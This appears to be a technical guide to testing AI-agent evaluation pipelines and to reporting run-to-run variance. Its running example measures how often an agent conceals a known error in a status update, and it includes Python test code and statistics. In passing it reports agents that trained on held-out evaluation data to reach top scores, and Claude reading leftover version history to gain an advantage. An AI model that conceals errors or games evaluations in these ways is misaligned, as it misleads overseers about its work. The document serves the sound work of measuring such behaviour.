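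Such bugs occur in mature software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, publishes Inspect, a widely used open framework for testing models. Inspect's release notes list a fix for truncated logs that the software had read as empty, and another for a bug that dropped records of what one task did while a second task was suppressing its own. Given an empty log, a detector that looks for admissions would report concealment, while one that looks for false statements would find none.

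### Trials without a verdict

The third assertion guards against the easiest mistake, treating a missing answer as good behaviour. *CORE-Bench is solved*, by the team behind a benchmark discussed below, mentions that another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successes.

Suppose the agent becomes slower and half of its 200 trials time out before it writes the update. In 8 of the 100 trials that finish, it conceals the error. If the code counts the unfinished trials as disclosures, the concealment rate appears to fall from 8% to 4%, although the agent is as honest as before.

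Inspect's default treatment of time limits can lead to this mistake. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a trial that reaches a limit ends early without an error, and Inspect still scores it, nearly always as "incorrect". This counts against the model in a test of ability, but in its favour in a test where concealment scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Evaluators of harmful behaviour therefore have to override this default, although it works well for ordinary benchmarks.

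Evaluators should also check that the limit is high enough. The institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task to see how much time and how many steps it needs. The UK AI Security Institute found in its work on hacking tasks that models with too small a budget appear less capable than they are.

Under the institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect marks an answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the required format, and keeps it in the denominator when calculating accuracy. If a grading model produces an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the trial unscored and removes it from the denominator, because the failure was in the measurement rather than the tested model. One correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict therefore give an accuracy of 1/2. If the third trial had instead broken down while the model was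 working, an evaluator could have told Inspect to score whatever the model had produced, and a score of "incorrect" would have made the accuracy 1/3.

Both figures are defensible, but an evaluator has to know which one the software computed. Two details of Inspect make this harder. If a scorer returns nothing, Inspect counts the trial as neither scored nor unscored. By default, Inspect also averages repeated trials of the same test case before counting. If one of two repeats is correct and the other has no verdict, the result is a score of 1.0, with one scored case and none unscored. Likewise, 200 repeats of the status update would appear as one scored case even if 40 had no verdict. The evaluator should therefore count individual trials.

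Retries can bias a rate even when every trial eventually gets a verdict. Suppose a bug crashes half of the trials in which the agent would have concealed the error, perhaps because those updates tend to contain a character that the logging code can't handle. Out of 100 trials, 4 end in concealment, 4 crash and 92 end in disclosure. If the pipeline reruns crashed trials until they finish, the measured rate will be about 4/96, or 4.2%, when the true rate is 8%. The institute's *Handling Errors* warns of this and advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried trials differ significantly from the rest. A retry in Inspect can also repeat the whole trial when only the scoring failed, which replaces the model's answer with a new one. Rerunning the detector on the stored transcript avoids this.

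If errors remain, the evaluator can calculate how much they could affect the result. With 16 concealments, 184 disclosures and 10 errors, the concealment rate would be 7.6% (16/210) if none of the failed trials would have shown concealment, and 12.4% (26/210) if all of them would have. This assumes that the agent noticed the error in all ten failed trials. These limits do not account for sampling error.

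Some service faults look like model behaviour. Meta restricts a customer's access key after repeated policy violations, and the institute's *Model Providers* explains that requests with a restricted key can return a refusal for every prompt. An evaluator who sends a model hundreds of dangerous requests might trigger this restriction, and the model would then look perfectly safe in the results. Inspect doesn't treat a refusal as an error by default, so the evaluator has to check why the trials ended.

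### Trials in which the agent never noticed the error

The rate leaves out trials in which the agent never noticed the error. An agent can't conceal or disclose an error it doesn't know about, so counting its silence as either would be wrong.

Leaving in the trials where the agent never noticed the error also mixes how often it notices the error with how often it conceals an error it has noticed, and these rates can change separately. With 16 concealments in 250 trials, 200 of them eligible, the agent conceals the error in 6.4% of all trials and 8% of eligible ones. Suppose that after an edit to its instructions it checks its work less carefully, notices the error in only 100 of 250 trials and conceals it in 8. The share of all trials halves to 3.2%, but the share of eligible trials is still 8%. An evaluator who looked only at the share of all trials would report an improvement, although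 the agent has become less careful and no more honest.

It is hard to tell whether the agent noticed the error. The evaluator could look for a remark about it in the agent's working notes, but an agent that is about to conceal something may be less likely to write it down. If the agent notices the error in 200 trials, discloses it in 184 and conceals it in 16, the true concealment rate is 8%. But if it leaves a remark in every disclosure trial and in only half of the concealment trials, a pipeline that keeps only the trials with a remark will keep 184 disclosures and 8 concealments. The measured rate will then be 8/192, or 4.2%.

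A safer rule uses an event that the evaluator controls or can observe directly, such as the correct figure appearing in a tool result before anyone asks for the update. This shows only that the agent had the information, and in some trials the agent will have overlooked it. But the rule doesn't depend on what the agent later writes. The evaluator can reduce the remaining doubt by making the error hard to miss, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. Planted transcripts should include one in which the agent never saw the error, so that the evaluator will notice if this rule changes.

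### Borderline cases

Many checks that seem to test the pipeline depend on what the model does. A common example is "The agent called the lookup tool". A correct pipeline can't make the model call a tool, so this check can fail even when the pipeline has no bug. The evaluator can instead assert that if the model asked for a tool, the pipeline ran it and stored the result. The original assertion is also sound if the evaluator uses a stub model that always asks for the tool.

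Anthropic found that checks for a particular sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. In one benchmark task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but it failed the test.

Similar splits work elsewhere:

| Check that depends on the model or the provider | What the evaluator can assert instead |
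|---|---|
| The model replies in valid JSON (a structured text format) | The parser handles both valid and broken JSON correctly |
| No trial ends in an error | Every error has a record and stays out of the rate |
| At least 200 trials are eligible | With fewer, the pipeline reports that it has too little data |
| The rate is above zero | The pipeline reports zero concealments with a proper upper limit |

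The checks in the last two rows are useful but don't belong among the assertions. A short run of eligible trials may mean that the scenario has stopped working. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. Someone should read the transcripts when such results appear, but correct code can produce them too, so they should trigger warnings.

A limit on errors is the hardest case. Inspect can stop an evaluation if, say, more than 10% of its trials end in errors. A provider's outage could trigger this limit even when the evaluator's code has no bug, but a run with so many errors still shouldn't produce a headline figure. It is sensible to declare the run invalid and repeat it later, without telling engineers that their code is broken.

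### The running example in three layers

The first layer tests the detector by itself, on planted transcripts:

```python
PLANTED = {
    "update_corrects_the_figure":     "disclosed",
    "update_omits_the_error":         "concealed",
    "update_says_no_upload_errors":   "concealed",
    "agent_never_saw_the_error":      "ineligible",
}

def test_detector_on_planted_transcripts():
    for name, known_verdict in PLANTED.items():
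        transcript = load(name)
        assert detector(transcript) == known_verdict
        assert detector(transcript) == known_verdict    # same again
```

The third transcript is meant to catch a detector that just searches for the word "errors". Its update uses the word only to say that the upload went through without any, so such a detector would wrongly call it a disclosure. The institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* also recommends including edge cases when testing text-matching detectors. A set containing only concealments would be too weak, since a detector that flags every transcript would pass.

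The second layer runs the whole pipeline with a stub model that returns five prepared behaviours:

```python
def test_pipeline_with_stub_model():
    stub = StubModel([CONCEALS, DISCLOSES, DISCLOSES,
                      NEVER_LOOKS, TIMES_OUT])
    result = run_trials(5, model=stub)
    assert result.counts == {"concealed": 1, "disclosed": 2,
                             "ineligible": 1, "error": 1}
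    assert result.rate == 1 / 3
```

The expected rate is one concealment in three eligible trials. A pipeline that counted the timeout as a disclosure would give 1/4, and one that also included the ineligible trial would give 1/5. A second stub test should contain no eligible trials, to check that the code doesn't divide by zero.

Only the third layer calls the real model:

```python
def test_live_run_is_complete():
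    result = run_trials(260, model=REAL_MODEL)
    assert set(result.counts) <= {"concealed", "disclosed",
                                  "ineligible", "error"}
    assert sum(result.counts.values()) == 260
    assert all(t.complete for t in result.trials if t.has_verdict)
    publish(result.counts, result.rate, result.interval)
```

No assertion checks how often the agent conceals the error, so the test passes whether that happens in 2% of trials or 60%. Because `publish` comes last, a run with missing trials or damaged transcripts stops before publishing its result.

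The live layer is still necessary. Real models produce formats, lengths and failures that nobody thought to stub, and providers change how their services respond. If the first two layers pass and the live layer fails, the bug is probably in a case that the prepared answers don't cover. The evaluator can save the transcript, work out the right verdict and add both to the planted set.

### Stub models and repeated trials in open frameworks

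The design of *Inspect*, a framework the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs, suits this division. According to its documentation, an evaluation has a dataset of test cases, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The scorer is a separate function that receives the recorded state of a trial, so an evaluator can pass it a planted transcript without calling a model.

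For the second layer, developers can connect their own model to Inspect. The institute's *Model APIs* describes a class whose `generate()` method handles the exchange with the model. A stub is a version of this class whose `generate()` returns prepared text. For repeated trials, the institute's *inspect ai* reference lists an `epochs` option, along with options for time limits, retries and errors.

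EvalScope's *Custom Model Evaluation*, a guide to another open framework, also uses a stub, called MockLLM, to show how to add a model. A package of the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python software, runs as a separate server. It reads its answers from a file and can imitate network delays, which is useful for testing timeouts. An agent can connect to such a server as if it were a real model provider, so the test also covers the code that sends requests and reads replies.

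Evaluators can write a stub's answers themselves or record them from a real model. Writing them is better for testing rare events, such as a timeout at a particular moment, because waiting for one to happen could take a long time. Recorded answers better reproduce the untidy formatting of real output, but they go out of date when the provider changes its format.

Neither kind reacts to what the agent's developers change. A stub gives the same answer whether or not the prompt includes an instruction to report errors. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* calls for better test doubles (stand-ins for tools and other components) that also reproduce how a tool's description affects the agent's reasoning. Until those exist, a stub can at least save the prompt it receives. The evaluator can then assert that the prompt included the instruction to report errors, which catches an accidental deletion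 immediately, without statistics.

### What faulty pipelines have done to scores

The best-known example of a faulty pipeline comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives agents the code and data from scientific papers and asks them to reproduce particular results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixing bugs and using a less constrained scaffold, the code that gives a model its instructions and tools. It names three faults: grading that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", ambiguous tasks, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly.

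The benchmark's team gives a fuller account in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing the team's standard scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% before anyone changed the grading. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the higher score as 77.78%, or 35 of 45 tasks. Corrections to nine tasks then raised the score to 95%. The team accepted the agent's answers to eight of them after checking by hand, and removed the ninth because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

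About 36 of the 53 points came from changing the scaffold, and no pipeline assertion would have caught that, because the old scaffold did what its developers intended. It even outperformed Claude Code when both ran an earlier model, Opus 4.1. The other 17 points are stronger evidence for testing one's own code.

The grading fault had an instructive cause. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of one further run. With three runs, the usual formula is:

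    mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If they are 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, s is 0.1 and the interval runs from about 95.6 to 96.6. If all three are 96.124991, s is zero and the interval is that single number. The grader was therefore lenient when results varied, but when they were identical it would reject even an answer correctly rounded to two decimal places. Planting one such answer would have exposed this.

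The split between scaffold and grading may also depend on the order in which the team made the changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) presents a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. On it, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with the old type of scaffold and 90% with Claude Code, a gap of 8 points rather than 36. The task sets and settings differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the apparent effect of the scaffold may have come from faulty tasks. Scaffolds still matter on the corrected tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 51% with the old type and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI.

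Another fault affected METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Anthropic reports that several METR tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score. In code, the difference can be a single character, `>` instead of `>=`. Running more trials would not have corrected the results, because models that stopped at the target as instructed failed, while models that ignored the instruction did better.

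Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution for every task, meaning a known correct answer that should pass all the graders. For METR's tasks, that solution would have exposed the faulty grader only if it landed exactly on the target, because one that overshot would have passed. Planted transcripts are most useful near such boundaries, for example when an update only just discloses the error.

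Faults can also arise after grading. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, which discourages extreme values when fitting a curve to data. METR's headline measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Correcting the mistake lowered this figure by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones, though no model had changed. An evaluator can guard against some such mistakes by running the analysis code on invented data with a known answer. For instance, given 16 concealments and 184 disclosures, the code must return a concealment rate of 8.0%, with a Wilson interval of 5.0% to 12.6%.

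Leftovers from earlier trials can raise scores. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. Before each trial, the evaluator can assert that the working folder is identical to a clean copy. Whether that assertion passes depends only on the set-up code.

Planted transcripts protect only against faults that someone has already imagined or encountered. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose problems in the grading. Stronger agents solved tasks correctly in ways the team hadn't foreseen. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* shows how long it can take to find such problems. Its researchers started a second set with 30 tasks in other fields. After reviewing transcripts, they removed 12 tasks, added 6 and edited others, which left 24. They removed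 another five when transcripts from further agents revealed more errors. They used a model to flag suspicious transcripts, then checked those by hand. A set of planted transcripts needs the same upkeep, with a new transcript added for every wrong verdict a reader finds.

### A green suite and a worse agent

An obvious and correct objection is that all these tests will still pass if the agent gets worse. If the concealment rate rises from 8% to 40%, the detector still works, the stub test still passes and all 260 live trials are still accounted for. A manager who sees only that the tests passed may conclude that the agent is fine, when the result means only that the measurement worked.

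The rate therefore has to appear beside the build status, where the same people will see it at the same time:

    Pipeline tests:  passed
    Concealment:     80 of 200 eligible trials, 40.0%
                     (95% interval 33.5% to 46.9%)
    Previous run:    16 of 200, 8.0% (5.0% to 12.6%)
    Left out:        50 ineligible, 10 errors

A test's name should also describe what a pass means. `test_live_run_is_complete` does this, but `test_agent_honesty` would mislead anyone who saw it pass. Someone has to be responsible for reading the measured result, since a figure that no one is obliged to act on is easy to ignore. Whether that figure should also block a release is a separate decision.

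The objection is stronger for teams that build the agent than for outside evaluators. A product team writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools, so a jump in concealment may well come from a mistake it can fix. Anthropic advises such teams to keep a set of tasks the agent passes almost every time, and to treat a decline as a sign that something has broken. A stub that checks the prompt will catch a missing instruction, but not a new sentence that accidentally encourages the agent to sound confident. Only trials with the real model can reveal that problem, through a change in the rate of concealment.

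## How much identical runs differ, and how to report it

A jump in the concealment rate from 8% to 40% is obvious without statistics, but most changes are smaller. If a team repeats its 200 trials and the rate moves from 8% to 11%, the team has to judge whether the agent has become worse or whether two identical runs could easily differ that much. Published results seem to conflict on how serious this problem is. Some test suites give almost the same score every time, while scores on others vary between identical runs by more than the improvements that researchers announce.

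### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the model's recommended setting) ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts.

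Most papers report a single run. Here, a combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run was from the average.

| Model and scaffold | Score at the recommended temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
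| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier, since rounding on the server still varies. The standard deviations are slightly larger at temperature 0 in four of the six rows, but ten runs are too few to show that it makes the scores less steady. It did lower one model's score. With the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at 0. Testing it at 0 would therefore understate the score users would get at the recommended setting by 11 points.

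Transcripts still diverged at temperature 0, only later. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two trials first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

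Repeated attempts also show which tasks cause the variation. On R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so five attempts would produce both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. The agent solves some reliably and others almost never, and the tasks in between cause the score to vary.

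Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs of each version a comparison needs, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

    runs of each version = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the data, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs of each version, a two-point gain takes nine, and a five-point gain takes two. An improvement of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence, although many papers report such results.

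### One task, 52 trials of each agent

A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, which hides how much the result on any one task can vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents the same task many times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave late, and tried to improve it. The score was the program's AUC (the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one) on a million flights the agent never saw. The original program scored 0.7148.

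One study paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings, for 312 trials in all. The typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Very little of this variation came from the scoring, because retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

Small comparisons were therefore unreliable. When they averaged three trials from each of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Using essentially the same formula as above, we would need roughly 39 to 113 trials of each agent to tell two agents apart on one model, given the observed differences. But large effects were easy to see. Every trial that followed the task's rules improved on the original program, by an average of about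 0.023 with one model and 0.029 with the other.

The trials varied in conduct as well as skill. In ten of the 312 trials, or 3.2%, the agent broke the rules about data, for example by training its program on records set aside for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a team that ran an agent three times would see no violation 91% of the time. If a violation did occur and the team kept only the best result, it would probably keep the one obtained by breaking the rules.

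### A steady average of unsteady parts

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, seem to find much less variation. Their benchmark has 16 coding scenarios, each tried with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user, for 32 trials per run. Over five runs of one model, GLM-5.1, the quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. They take this as a sign that the benchmark is stable despite its small size.

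The index is steady partly because it averages six scores. Five come from a model that judges the transcripts, and one is the share of trials that pass formal checks such as software tests. The results of those checks were much less steady:

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the 32 cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. These counts imply that the pass rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the index varies by less than 1. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the index's variance to the formal checks. An evaluator interested in one behaviour, such as concealment, can't assume that it is steady because the overall index is.

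### What carries over to other tasks

The size of the suite explains much of the apparent disagreement. Accuracy in *MemCode* (2026) varied by at most 0.84 points across six runs of 1,540 questions at temperature 0. *STALE* (2026) used only 20 test cases, each worth 5 points, and its standard deviations were between 1.7 and 4.7 points. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete reruns of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, and the variation did not change the ranking of the models. These results suggest that a few runs are enough to compare models whose scores are far apart on a large suite.

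Even in a fairly large test suite, variation between runs can be mistaken for a small effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its developers removed components that run after the ranking of diagnoses and so can't affect it, yet accuracy on 624 cases changed by up to 2.4 points. A reader who didn't know how the system works would naturally have concluded that one of those components was lowering accuracy.

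Identical runs also differ on tasks other than coding. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a browser. Taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt, which could not happen if every attempt gave the same result.

These figures don't establish how much a test of concealment will vary. A standard deviation of 1.5 points applies to 500 coding tasks that the agent solves about a third of the time. For 200 independent trials of the status update, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and a change on the server could add to that. Most of these studies also measured ability, which may vary more or less than honesty does. Evaluators can use these studies' method, but they have to measure the variation in their own test.

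### Variation between tasks and within them

Suppose a suite has N tasks and the evaluator makes m trials of each. Every task has its own true rate p, and the observed rate for that task is p plus a chance error with variance p(1 − p)/m. Let B be the variance of the true rates between tasks, and W the average of p(1 − p) within them. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides both parts by N:

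    variance of the mean score = B / N + W / (N × m)

B/N reflects which tasks the suite happens to contain. W/(N × m) reflects the luck of the individual trials.

An evaluator who repeats a fixed suite needs only W/(N × m), because differences between the tasks can't make the score vary between runs. Estimating how the agent does on new tasks of the same kind requires B/N as well, and more trials of the old tasks don't reduce that term.

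In the previous example, the agent conceals the error 32% of the time in a quarter of scenarios and never in the others, so B is 0.0192 and W is 0.0544. With ten trials in each of 20 scenarios, the standard error is 1.6 points for repeating the same scenarios and 3.5 points for using new ones.

It is possible to estimate both variances from the coding studies. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1, the standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11, and B is also about 0.11. For GLM-5.1's formal checks, the pass counts give a W of 0.128 and a B of 0.074. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

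| Test | Same tasks, one run | Same tasks, all runs | New tasks, one run | New tasks, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 500 tasks, ten runs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.1, 32 cases, five runs | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

Ten runs make the score on the 500 tasks very precise, but they reduce the uncertainty in the forecast for new tasks only from 2.1 to 1.6 points. More runs could not reduce it below 1.5 points.

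The benefit of repetition is smaller still when tasks have predictable outcomes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14%, compared with about 29% for DeepSWE-preview and 39% for GLM-5.1's formal checks. Agents that work through many steps may therefore gain more from repeated trials than models that write one answer, though three data sets with different temperatures can't establish this.

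Evaluators still need to repeat runs to find out where the variation comes from. With one trial per task, they can't tell a suite in which the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task from one in which it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems.

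Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's advice on statistics, considers true-or-false questions for which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Averaging repeated answers to each question can bring it down towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4.

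### Clustered errors

Many evaluators pool all their trials and compute one interval as if the trials were independent. Zhou and colleagues show that pooling each model's 495 results this way gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for generalising to new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for rerunning the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

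Clustered standard errors correct the interval for new tasks. A cluster is a group of results that tend to go together, such as repeated trials of one scenario or several questions about one text. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster:

    clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here n is the number of results, s_i and s_j are two different results from one cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If the results are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

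The correction can be large even when no question appears twice. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.62 points, against an ordinary one of 0.86. The 32 cases in *AgentLens* are also related, because each scenario appears with two users. If both versions of a scenario always had the same pass rate, the 5.6 points in the table above would rise to nearly 8.

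With the same number of trials in every scenario, there is a simpler way to get almost the same answer. The evaluator computes the rate for each scenario, takes the standard deviation of those rates and divides it by the square root of the number of scenarios. Suppose two versions of the agent each have 20 trials in ten scenarios, with these numbers of concealments:

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
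|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| New version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The old version's rate is still 8%, but its standard error is 2.9 points instead of the 1.9 that 200 independent trials would give.

### Paired comparison

The concealment rate fell by 4 points, from 8% to 4%. If the evaluator treats the two versions as separate experiments, the standard error of this fall is 3.3 points. But both versions faced the same scenarios, and in both, scenario J led to more concealments than scenario B. A paired comparison removes these shared differences by calculating the fall within each scenario first. The falls are −1, 0, 0, −1, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 and 2 concealments, and the standard error of the 4-point fall drops to 2.3 points.

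Miller gives the general relation, where r is the correlation between the two versions' results:

    paired SE = √( SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × r × SE_old × SE_new )

In the example, SE_old is 2.9, SE_new is 1.6 and r is 0.6. Pairing improves precision as much as doubling the number of scenarios would, and it requires only keeping the results for each scenario. Even so, a fall of 4 points is only 1.7 standard errors, so the evaluator would need more scenarios before announcing an improvement. Miller suggests publishing the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation whenever two models face the same questions.

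Pairing by scenario doesn't protect against changes over time. If evaluators run all trials of the old version on Monday and all trials of the new one on Tuesday, an overnight server change will look like a difference between the versions. Evaluators can avoid this by alternating the two versions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a larger model a day after a smaller one, and it scored 0.0091 higher. To see whether the delay was responsible, they compared the first and second halves of the larger model's trials, which had the same average. They also found a gain of similar size in an earlier experiment, where the two models' trials had overlapped in time. They consider a server change unlikely but can't exclude it.

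### Five runs that don't fit one rate

Everything so far assumes that each task's rate stays the same from run to run. An evaluator can test this by splitting the trials into runs. Suppose that 200 trials of the status update, all in the same scenario, consist of five runs of 40 on different days. Two evaluators each count 16 concealments:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
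| First evaluator | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Second evaluator | 0 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

Both would report 8%, with a Wilson interval of 5.0% to 12.6%. If the rate is 8% throughout, each run should have 3.2 concealments on average, with a variance of 40 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 2.94. The chi-square statistic compares the actual variation with this expectation:

    χ² = Σ (concealments in the run − 3.2)² / 2.94

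A chi-squared statistic comparing five runs with one estimated rate has four degrees of freedom. If the runs differ only by chance, it should average about 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

The first evaluator's counts give 6.4. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 17% of the time, so the counts are consistent with a single rate even though they range from 1 to 6. The second evaluator's counts give 22.7, which chance would reach about once in 7,000 attempts. The approximation behind these probabilities is rough when the expected counts are so small, but 22.7 is still far too high to fit a single rate.

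The second evaluator's data are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than independent trials with one rate would. Their variance is about 5.7 times (22.7/4) what we would expect by chance. The 200 trials give only about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.6 points instead of 1.9. An interval calculated from the five daily rates would run from below zero to about 21%. The evaluator shouldn't publish the Wilson interval, which assumes that the trials are independent.

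With only five runs, the test detects variation only when it reaches about 2.4 times the expected amount, so a passing result doesn't prove that the rate is constant. The test also assumes that all trials use one scenario, or that the evaluator draws new scenarios at random for each run. When every run repeats the same varied set of scenarios, the totals should vary less than the formula predicts. For DeepSWE-preview's 500 tasks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the actual figure was 1.5. For such a suite, the evaluator should calculate the expected variance from W instead.

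### Why runs may disagree

If the runs clearly disagree, the evaluator should look for the cause as well as widening the interval. The second evaluator found 15 concealments on two days and one on the other three, so the overall rate of 8% may not describe the agent on any day. The evaluator should first find out what those two days had in common.

Identical runs may differ because the company serving the model changed it between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of their models and the versions of their agents, but the services chose which build of each model to run and didn't record it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives an example of how hard such a change is to detect. The researchers ran an unchanged agent on 20 games once in August and nine more times in September. The August score of 53.56 was 5.03 points above the average of all ten runs. Their records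 showed identical settings, but they couldn't rule out a change on the provider's side. Chance alone could also explain the gap, since one of the September scores was even higher.

The same model can also perform differently on different servers. Podivilov and colleagues got an average of 67.3 for GLM-5.1 on their own server but 60.6 in a single run through OpenRouter, a gap about seven times the standard deviation of their repeated runs. Kimi K2.6 came last in their ranking with 28.1, and the transcripts showed that OpenRouter's software was garbling the model's instructions to its tools. A fault like this affects many trials at once and would make one day's results differ sharply from the next day's.

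Faults can also cause trials to end without a verdict. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests the software in car displays, ran six scenarios five times each and found that most of the variation came from trials that ended in an error. The verdicts the agent did reach were consistent.

The difference may also come from the evaluator's own set-up, such as a changed data file, reused answers or notes left over from an earlier trial. The evaluator can compare the dates, version codes and error counts of the unusual runs with those of the others, and read some transcripts from each. If a fault caused the difference, the affected runs are invalid and should be repeated. If the model itself changed, the evaluator should report separate rates for the periods before and after the change. If the evaluator finds no cause, they should report all five rates and state that they disagree.

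### What to put in the report

Readers need enough information to repeat the measurement and to see what the interval covers. They need the settings and dates, because the rate may change with either, and the rate for each run, because a total would hide whether the runs agree. With only two or three runs, it is better to list the results than to calculate an elaborate interval. *ORAgentBench* (2026), for example, reports the standard deviation of three runs as a description of the results rather than as a confidence interval.

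A report that gives only one run should also say how the evaluator chose it. *MemCode* gives 78.12% as its main result and says that this is slightly below the average of 78.26% over six runs. Including this takes one sentence and shows that the main result wasn't chosen for being the best.

For a suite with several scenarios, the report should add the number of scenarios, the rate in each and the clustered standard error. For the first evaluator's test, which has only one scenario, a complete report can be short:

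    Behaviour     Agent conceals a known error in a status update
    Model         Example Model, version of 20 August 2026, hosted service
    Settings      Temperature 1, no fixed seed, simulated tools
    Versions      Instructions 12, scenario 3, detector 4
    Dates         1–5 September 2026, one run per day
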